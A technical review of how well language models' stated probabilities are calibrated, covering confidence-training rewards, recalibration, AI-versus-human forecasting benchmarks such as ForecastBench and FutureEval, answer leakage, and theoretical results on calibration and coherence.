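With the correctness reward alone, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers, 37% on the first set and 46% on the others, as happens when a model says it is almost certain every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error on the familiar type of question and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

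The base model's error of 0.53 is in its stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, including some from the Qwen family, are well calibrated, but they measured answer probability, so the two results don't conflict. Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each answer follows a question, but not for writing that frequency down.

Part of the improvement came from the model analyzing its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. When the researchers left this analysis out of the trained model's replies, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But asking the ordinary reasoning model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the training reward contributed far more to the improvement than the analysis did.

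The trained model's resolution was modest. Its Brier score on the familiar questions was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for stating 62% every time. The model was also inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks. Over repeated attempts, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%, as they would if it gave one date 70% and another 60%. The ordinary reasoning model was considerably less consistent.

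The result was similar in mathematics, where the Brier term reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty reached 0.08 and was also the best calibrated on other subjects. But its accuracy on those subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation stage.

### Training on events that have since happened

Answer keys cover what people already know. Questions about the future can supply a truth signal that wasn't in any training text, once the outcome is known. Each question also fixes the event in advance, so a model can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong. This makes log loss safe to use as a reward.

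Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, collected 11,355 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They left the forecasting models unchanged and trained a separate one-billion-parameter model to correct the models' forecasts. This calibrator takes the question and the original forecast and produces a new probability. They trained it on the outcomes of earlier questions and the spread of human forecasts. The test questions all resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the tested models' training data ended.

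For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. Platt scaling, a simpler method, achieved most of this gain, reaching 0.129 and 0.034. Unlike Platt scaling, the calibrator can correct two forecasts of 70% differently if the questions differ, so it can also improve resolution. Learning from human forecasts contributed little here, since training on outcomes alone gave a Brier score of 0.128.

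Dai and colleagues also tested two forecasters whose developers had trained the model itself on outcomes by reinforcement learning. The reward for OpenForecaster-8B combined accuracy with the Brier score, and the reward for Future-as-a-label-32B was based on log loss. A second test used 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a market whose data wasn't used to train the calibrator.

| Forecaster | Metaculus and Polymarket: Brier | Calibration error | Kalshi: Brier | Calibration error |
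|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B (trained from it) | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibrator | 0.137 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B (trained from it) | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| Qwen3-32B with calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Training on outcomes helped both forecasters on the first set. On Kalshi, the larger one had worse calibration and a worse Brier score than the model it came from. Platt scaling also made calibration worse there. A correction learned on one set of questions can therefore make forecasts worse on another, even when both sets consist of yes-or-no questions about the news. The calibrator did better, but it had an advantage on the first set because it had learned from the same two platforms.

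### Judging scientific evidence

A harder test of transfer comes from biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that a hypothesis was true, given the results of up to 16 other experiments. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. A hypothesis might state that a certain drug increases a certain gene's activity in a certain cell line. A real measurement, which the model didn't see, determined whether each hypothesis was true.

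Half of the hypotheses were true by design, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Over 6,000 cases, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288. Yet both models' probabilities were informative. Opus 5 gave the true hypothesis the higher probability in about 75% of random pairs of one true and one false hypothesis. The main problem was that the stated probabilities were too low overall.

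Expecting most of these hypotheses to fail may be more reasonable than it looks. In the original drug data, only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, and in the second field, about 10% of the pairs of gene and cell line show a dependency. Forecasts based on those rates would be too low on a test with artificially balanced cases. The third field draws on a catalog of published associations, where positive results are abundant, and there Opus 5 scored 0.202 and beat the constant forecast. But when Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking of hypotheses got worse, so the base rate can't be the whole explanation.

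Fitting Platt scaling separately in each field lowered Opus 5's score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.206. Recalibration can therefore correct most of their deficit when graded cases from the same field are available.

Igoe and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with the reward $1 - (p - \theta)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The reward needs no correctness term because the model doesn't choose the hypothesis. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193 and its calibration error from 0.310 to 0.032. The model also became slightly better than Opus 5 at ranking hypotheses. Another version, which produces the probability through an added numerical output instead of writing it, had a Brier score of 0.177 but was less well calibrated.

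To test whether the training carries over to a new field, the researchers trained this numerical version on two fields and tested it on the third. They compared it with the untrained Qwen3 and with a version trained on all three fields.

| Field left out | Brier: untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
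| Genes needed for growth | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Calibration largely carried over to the new field, but the ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones did not. Training on two fields can teach a model how extreme its probabilities should be without teaching it the facts of another field. In every field, half of the hypotheses were true, so a model could keep much of the calibration gain by learning that its forecasts should average 50%. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this balanced design may explain the transfer. In two of the three fields, the transferred model still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

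The same study also checked whether models change their probabilities by the right amount as evidence arrives. All of them overreacted. When the untrained Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its changes in log-odds were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. After training, the version that writes its probability made changes of close to the right size. Part of the measured overreaction is random variation between replies, which would make any model that samples its text look worse than it is.

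Better probabilities may also help in choosing experiments. One procedure used the trained model to calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most. Its first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model's first choice when that model was simply asked to choose. However, the researchers measured information with the same trained model, which favors the procedure. When they instead measured the probability given to the true conclusion, the procedure was only slightly ahead of Opus 5.

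### Long replies, imperfect graders and missing outcomes

A single percentage doesn't suit a reply of several paragraphs. If a biography contains ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 35%, and a reader can't tell from either figure which claim to doubt. In 2024 Neil Band and colleagues proposed calling a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first trained a model to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", and then rewarded it when a language model simulating a reader gave good probabilities after reading the text. This method scores words like "probably" by their effect on the reader, so nobody has to assign them a number in advance, but it assumes that real readers interpret the words as the simulated reader does.

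Every method of this kind calibrates a model's stated confidence to the grader's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a group of questions, and the grader accepts all the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. The grader accepts 64% of the answers, so the reward trains the model to state 64% confidence. If the grader is a similar language model that shares half of the first model's mistakes, it accepts 80%, and the model learns to state 80%. A calibration test that uses the same grader would show no error in either case. Simple grading programs make the opposite mistake and reject right answers. Damani and colleagues counted an answer to the two-paragraph questions as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong.

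Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer confident replies, training on their preferences may also teach models to overstate their confidence.

Some questions, such as Lorenz and Fritz's malware risks, have no grader, so developers can only hope that calibration learned on other questions carries over. The Kalshi and biology results suggest that it sometimes does, but a model's percentages in a new field may be uninformative even when they are roughly the right size.

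In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called Scientist AI. Their system would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether its content is true. To do this, it would look for theories that explain all the data, including why people write false things. If a thousand web pages claimed that the Earth is flat, for example, human error would explain them better than a flat Earth would. In principle, this could give probabilities for claims that nobody has graded. The paper only proposes the system and reports no measurements of its calibration.

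## Language models as forecasters of future events

A language model forecasting next month's election can't have memorized the result or find it by searching, because the election hasn't happened yet. Human forecasters face the same difficulty, so questions about the future allow the most direct comparison between models and people, including the superforecasters who did best in the tournament that began in 2011.

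### ForecastBench and FutureEval

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which has two kinds of yes-or-no question. A program writes "dataset questions" from templates, using data series such as share prices and economic statistics (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, July 2026). "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are often about one-off events. Developers may enter systems that use search, extra training or several models at once.

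Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the published code to explain the scoring. Each round has 250 questions of each kind. For market questions, forecasters also see the market's price ten days before the forecasts are due, which they can read as a probability. ForecastBench takes the squared error of the forecast and subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the due date. If $a$ is the average of these differences, the published score is

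$$100\left(1 - \sqrt{C + a}\right),$$

where $C$ is the market's own average squared error, about 0.077 in August 2026. A forecaster as accurate as the due-date price has $a = 0$ and scores 72.3. The superforecasters' $a$ is −0.0173, which gives 75.6.

The forecasting site Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February. It has three parts: a leaderboard of models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for developers' forecasting bots, and human baselines from the site's users and from selected professionals. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, which brings together eleven Metaculus analyses, notes that Metaculus staff write the questions by hand and that some are numeric or multiple-choice. Even the basic entries on the model leaderboard use current news and combine five forecasts, whereas ForecastBench's basic entries do neither.

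Metaculus uses a score based on log loss to compare forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave the actual outcome a 60% chance beats someone who gave it 50% by $100\ln(0.6/0.5)$, or about 18 points.

### Results against people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a small sample can hide a real difference. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for the AI systems.

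Dominus reports that the 39 superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since resolved. The AI entries answered up to 3,076 other questions, so the comparison relies on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by 1 December.

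On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated he had spent under 150 hours on it, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck matters a great deal. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the best forecasters.

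FutureEval has a stronger design because each season ten professionals and the bots forecast the same new questions. The table combines figures from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A negative score means the team of the ten best bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
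| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given; p = 0.935 |

The summer p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the true difference could have been several points in either direction. The bots' improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be noise. However, the near-tie applies only to the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and professionals took the top four places on the individual leaderboard.

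Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions, though these results are much better evidence for "equal" than for "beat".

### Equal scores with different calibration

None of these results measures calibration. Murphy's decomposition shows that a Brier score combines calibration with resolution, and Metaculus's score also combines the two. Suppose half of a set of events happen. One forecaster gives each event a probability of 80% or 20%, and the events happen at those rates. Another gives each event 93% or 7%, and they happen 82% and 18% of the time. Both forecasters have a Brier score of about 0.16, but the second is overconfident by 11 points on every question.

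Nel did publish reliability figures, for the 300 Kalshi questions of his KalshiBench. He tested bare models, which saw each question and its rules but had no search and no later correction. Claude Opus 4.5 did best:

| Average forecast | Questions | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 19% |
| 15% | 32 | 19% |
| 25% | 42 | 33% |
| 36% | 31 | 35% |
| 44% | 36 | 33% |
| 57% | 34 | 35% |
| 64% | 29 | 72% |
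| 75% | 24 | 54% |
| 85% | 16 | 69% |
| 95% | 20 | 70% |

The forecasts are too extreme at both ends. Calculated from this table, the reliability term is 0.020, resolution is 0.034 and uncertainty is 0.241, which together give the published Brier score of 0.227. Miscalibration therefore cancelled more than half of the improvement Claude made by separating likely events from unlikely ones, leaving a skill score of only 0.057.

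Some of the measured miscalibration is noise. If Claude's forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the reliability term would still have averaged about 0.006 and the expected calibration error about 0.06. Claude's expected calibration error was 0.120, about twice that. Nel contrasts it with 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters, but those figures don't come from the same questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would probably have scored above 0.05 on Nel's 300 questions.

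Like GPT-5.2, three other models apparently reported confidence in their own answers instead of the probability of "yes". Comparing their answers with the numbers they gave reveals the problem.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 50% or more | Average confidence in answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
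| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 80.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 81.7% | 65.7% |

Only Claude's numbers roughly match its answers. The average confidence counts a forecast of 20% as 80% confidence in "no", so it is correct under either reading of the numbers. On this measure, every model is overconfident, by between 4.5 and 16 points. Nel concludes that longer reasoning harms calibration and bases this mainly on GPT-5.2 having the worst published error, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out when confidence is measured this way.

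### Better estimates inside the model

Training a model to forecast can make it more accurate without making its stated confidence reliable. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers trained from Qwen3-8B with rewards for forecasting. The questions were open-ended, so the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. Another language model then judged whether the answer matched what happened. The forecaster was overconfident at all ten sampling temperatures the researchers tried, over 29,600 replies to 296 questions.

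The researchers then fitted probes to the activations the model produced while it reasoned. One kind of probe averages the activations over all the tokens, and another learns which tokens to weight most. The probes had a much lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence. The result also held for two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers left unchanged. They fitted the probes for these models to 11,835 replies and tested them on 2,960 others.

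Training on thousands of graded forecasts can teach the probes how far to lower their percentages, as ordinary recalibration would. Their lower error therefore doesn't by itself show that the model encodes accurate probabilities that it fails to report.

The study's tests of the model's reasoning give further evidence that the text omits some of what affects the forecast. The researchers removed an article from the prompt and checked whether the forecast and the written reasoning changed. When the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning stayed the same 23% of the time. Changes in the model's behavior correlated more strongly with changes in the probe's output (0.57) than with changes in the reasoning (0.22). When the researchers inserted a made-up article instead, the reasoning omitted its influence only 2.9% of the time.

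A larger model from the same family had its answer and confidence mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning. In long calculations, by contrast, a model usually can't predict its answer in advance. A developer could save computation by skipping the reasoning when the model's immediate answers all agree. Sarfati and colleagues cut the generated text by 30 to 47% this way without losing accuracy.

### What pooling and recalibration add

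The systems that match the best human forecasters use language models as part of a larger process. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and cap it to keep it from getting too close to 0% or 100%.

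The improvement from recalibration gives a minimum for how miscalibrated the raw forecasts were. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025. Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same groups, so it can improve the score only by reducing the reliability term, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and observed frequency. That term must have been at least 0.016 before scaling, which corresponds to a typical gap of at least about 13 percentage points.

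Combining forecasts can improve resolution, but it can also create a new calibration error. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Each says 70% or 30%, and each is calibrated. When both say 70%, the event happens with probability

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84\%,$$

but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. If both had the same clue, 70% would be right. The correct adjustment thus depends on how much information the forecasters share, and a developer can learn it from past outcomes.

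Peng and colleagues tested such learned combinations on ForecastBench. They arranged 70 model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and asked whether two weaker models in a group could match the strongest one. A learned weighted average of some weaker pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups, and came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score in the rest. They tried 1,121 pairs, about 70 per group, so some of the best pairs may have done well partly by luck. They report that the gains generally came with good calibration, and that recalibrating the individual models couldn't generally explain them. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

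A miscalibrated model can improve a calibrated market's forecasts. Suppose a market gives each of 200 events a 70% chance, and 140 happen. A model gives 50% to half of these events, of which 65 happen, and 90% to the other half, of which 75 happen. The model's Brier score is 0.23, worse than the market's 0.21. But moving the market's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's gives 65% for the first half and 75% for the second, matching how often the events happened, and lowers the market's score to 0.2075.

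Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general formula. If $g$ is the existing forecast, $f$ is the model's and $y$ is the outcome, the best mixture lowers the Brier score by

$$\frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(g-y)]\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]} .$$

A language model is useful if its disagreements with a market predict the market's errors, even when the market is more accurate overall. On 4,974 questions, the best of four bare models had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated forecasts of markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining all four models with those forecasts, then recalibrating, still improved the score by 3.35%. The models contributed more on questions where the market had few traders.

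In systems like these, developers calibrate the final probability by fitting the weights and the correction curve to outcomes. The language models supply information, but their own percentages may still be badly wrong.

### Copying the market

A system that repeats a well-calibrated market price will be well calibrated too, without doing any forecasting. *Not So Fast* (July 2026), from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raises this objection to ForecastBench. It points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen.

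ForecastBench's own experiments show how much basic models depend on the market price. The institute ran them on the same market questions with and without the price. Dominus calculates that their median score was 51.5 without it, while answering 50% every time would score 50. With the price, their median score was 68.1, but copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models made the market's forecast worse.

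Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. His test uses the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in the entries' prompts and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or improved on the price they were shown, although Dominus describes them as losing to it.

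The objection also applies to people, since the superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating the market, with leads of 0.022 and 0.017 on the Brier score. Both leads are significant when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus defends testing them alone because other people had singled out both entries before his analysis. The result suggests that Cassi's system adds something to the market price, but the interval for its lead runs from 0.006 to 0.040, so the size of the contribution is uncertain.

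Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market in forecasting US Federal Reserve decisions. According to the system's explanation for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market trackers.

Hiding the market price from a model gives cleaner evidence of what the model contributes. When Tiwari and colleagues gave models the existing forecast, the possible gain from combining it with the models' own forecasts fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A model given the price tends to repeat it, including its errors, and so adds less. FutureEval's handwritten questions should also make copying harder when no market covers the same question.

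### Past questions and leaked answers

Live tests are slow, so developers often test models on questions whose outcomes are already known. The answer may then have been in the model's training data, or a search may return an article from after the event. Telling a model to ignore the answer doesn't solve the problem. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to treat the answers as unknown had Brier scores 52% different from those of models that hadn't been trained on the answers.

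Several early claims that models had matched the best human forecasters relied on tests with past questions. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd, but only after Platt scaling, which wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without scaling, the system scored 0.0999, and other researchers couldn't reproduce the result on different questions. A later system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results.

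If answers leak into a test, confident forecasts will come true more often than they would on new questions, so a system can look better calibrated than it is. The 2026 results from ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this problem because nobody knew the outcomes when the systems answered, but much of the evidence on calibration does not. Nel removed the most obvious leaks by using questions that resolved after the models' training data ended and by allowing no search. Tiwari and colleagues left at least 31 days between the end of a model's training data and the forecast date, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out every leak.

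### Which questions count

Good Judgment also objects to how the superforecasters worked and what they had to predict. They mostly worked alone and seldom revised their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams do better. ForecastBench's AI systems can use several models and have improved in the two years since the humans made their forecasts. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. FutureEval partly addresses this objection by bringing in professional forecasters every season. In July Good Judgment could still cite those professionals' large leads, but in September Metaculus published the spring result, which was much closer.

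Good Judgment also argues that many market questions are too easy to settle from a database, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its clients instead ask about new geopolitical risks, for which there is little data. The institute agrees that dataset questions may favor machines and therefore gives special weight to market questions, but Good Judgment objects that these include the same sort of question. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point is valid for calibration in particular, because a forecaster can be well calibrated on records and statistics and still be overconfident about a coup.

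People who build these systems also report such weaknesses. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, August 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. It compares their tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

Decision makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if a certain party wins. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the institute is preparing a new test. Calibration is harder to check for conditional forecasts because they can be scored only if their conditions come true. If each condition has a 20% chance, only about 200 of a thousand forecasts can be scored.

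## Whether a calibrated number is a belief about the world

When a language model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, this calibration alone does not show that the model knows anything about the events or that it is 70% sure of them. Two theorems, both usually explained with weather forecasts, help show why.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. For example, their probabilities of "rain" and "no rain" must add up to 100%. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a coherent forecaster who gives a chance of rain each day after seeing whether it rained on all the days before. The forecaster is then tested on a subset of days, such as those with a forecast near 30% or those after a wet day. Almost any rule can be used to choose the days, as long as it doesn't use the outcome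 of the day being chosen. Dawid proved that if the test goes on forever, the forecaster must give a probability of 1 to the share of wet days among those chosen approaching the average forecast for those days.

The forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The expected error each morning is therefore zero, whatever happened before, and these errors cancel out over a long series.

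The theorem is only about what the forecaster expects. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane points out that a person can coherently be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. That person expects perfect calibration and will probably be wrong within days.

Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives tomorrow's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it, and the maximum exceeds it on 80 of 100 days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. But by those same probabilities, tomorrow's chance is still 50%, so they give no reason to change the method. Recalibrating would be incoherent, because the original forecast already took the record into account, and the forecaster would be giving one event two probabilities on the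 same information. Dawid concluded that such a forecaster should recalibrate anyway.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model that answers a thousand test questions usually learns none of the results during the test. Without this feedback, even a coherent forecaster may expect to look miscalibrated, like the person who forecasts tosses of a bent coin without seeing them.

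### How to be calibrated about any weather

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. They treated forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather and wants the forecaster to fail.

A forecaster with a fixed rule loses this game. The opponent works out the forecast, makes it rain if the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, and keeps the day dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 points. Oakes (1985) had already shown that no fixed rule is calibrated for every kind of weather. The forecaster can win by choosing partly at random, because the opponent then has to set the weather without knowing the exact forecast.

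Foster and Hart (2021) give a simpler procedure than the original in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Suppose the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

1. Keep a balance for each of these values: the number of wet days after that forecast, minus the number there should have been. If it rained on six of the ten days with a 40% forecast, the balance of 40% is 6 − 4 = 2.
2. If some value has a balance of zero, forecast that value.
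3. Otherwise, find two neighboring values where the lower has a positive balance and the higher a negative one. Such a pair always exists, because the balance of 0% can't be negative and the balance of 100% can't be positive.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their balances.

Suppose the balance is 2 at 40% and −1 at 50%. The forecaster then says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If it rains, a 40% forecast moves the first balance from 2 to 2.6, but the likelier 50% forecast moves the second from −1 to −0.5. If it stays dry, a 40% forecast moves the first balance closer to zero, and a 50% forecast moves the second further away. The sum of the squared balances, now 5, rises on average by 0.42 if it rains and by 0.35 if it doesn't, so the opponent gains little from either choice.

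If the steps between the forecasts are small enough, the balances stay small relative to the number of days. A variant of the procedure guarantees that, in the long run, the expected calibration error is at most about half a step, which is five percentage points on this scale, or half a point if the forecaster uses whole percentages.

The procedure uses no weather data. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only repairs the record of past forecasts. In *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra conclude that a calibration test can't distinguish a forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities. They also describe a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who doesn't know them can also pass it with high probability.

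Calibration alone is therefore no evidence of knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, which also reflects resolution. They prove that anyone can improve a miscalibrated forecaster's score by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. In the long run, this removes at least the part of the score due to miscalibration, even if an opponent chooses the weather. Someone with no expertise can thus fix the calibration from past records, but still relies on the forecaster to sort days into wetter and drier ones.

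Language models that answer a quiz can't be using the random procedure, since nobody tells them the results between questions. Their calibration must come from elsewhere, such as their training. A model that gave its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer would also be calibrated, so researchers still have to look at resolution to find out whether a model knows anything about the individual questions.

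### Calibration on a different set of questions

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer on a test with 100 history questions and 100 medical ones. It gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the medical ones right, which is 70% overall, so it is perfectly calibrated on the test. A doctor who asks it only about medicine will find it overconfident by 20 points. On a test with four history questions for every medical one, the same model would be right 82% of the time and look underconfident.

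Real differences between sets of questions can be larger than this. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Qwen families. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence averaged 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about many little-known people and works. Estimating the error on PopQA from the SciQ result alone would have given a figure that was far too low.

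Multicalibration is a stronger demand. It requires calibration within every group $g$ on a chosen list:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f = p,\; x \in g) = p$$

for every probability $p$ that the forecaster uses in that group, where $x$ is the question. The groups may overlap, since one question can be about medicine, about children and in Spanish. To pass with history and medicine as the groups, the model in the example could give 90% to its history answers and 50% to its medical ones. It would then have some resolution as well.

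The result still depends on the list of groups. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, over the odd-numbered days and over the even-numbered days. But it always rains after two dry days, so a forecaster calibrated on the days that follow two dry ones must forecast 100% on them.

They also report that a forecaster who gets feedback can eventually pass every check on a list that includes all the selection rules a computer could apply. This again works on any sequence and needs no prior knowledge of the weather. But on regular weather like this, the forecaster can pass only by learning the pattern from the record.

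Multicalibration also takes far more data to check. Twenty subjects and ten confidence levels make 200 combinations, so a test of 1,000 questions has about five questions for each. With five questions at 70% confidence, the observed accuracy has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

### Calibrated probabilities that contradict one another

A model can be calibrated and still contradict itself. Suppose it assigns probabilities to 200 claims and, separately, to their negations:

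| Claims | Probability given | Number true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 claims | 70% | 70 |
| Their negations | 50% | 30 |
| 100 other claims | 30% | 30 |
| Their negations | 50% | 70 |

Of the 200 statements given a probability of 50%, 100 are true. The statements given 70% and 30% are also true at those rates, so the calibration error is zero. But the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 120% in the first half of the test and 80% in the second.

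A bettor could exploit probabilities that don't add up to one. If the model buys tickets at its own probabilities, it pays 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a claim is true and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the model loses 20 cents either way. In the second half of the test, the bettor buys both tickets from the model for 80 cents and collects a dollar. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

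Averaging can remove the contradiction. If a claim is given 70% and its negation 50%, the negation implies 50% for the claim, so averaging gives 60% for the claim and 40% for its negation. Making this correction to every pair lowers the average Brier score from 0.23 to 0.22, and the reduction would be the same whichever claims were true. But the statements given 60% are true 70% of the time, so the forecasts are now coherent but miscalibrated, and neither property guarantees the other.

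In *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (ICML 2026), Matta, Naphade and Zou measured logical contradictions in language models' confidence with a test called CoherenceBench. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Random percentages would do so about half the time, so the models did better than chance but still contradicted themselves often. Common methods of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged.

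Matta and colleagues then trained a model by directly penalizing how much a bettor could win from it. This improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike the training questions. The comparison favors their method because it trains for coherence. Coherent probabilities can also be completely wrong, as Kadane's example of the odd-numbered days shows.

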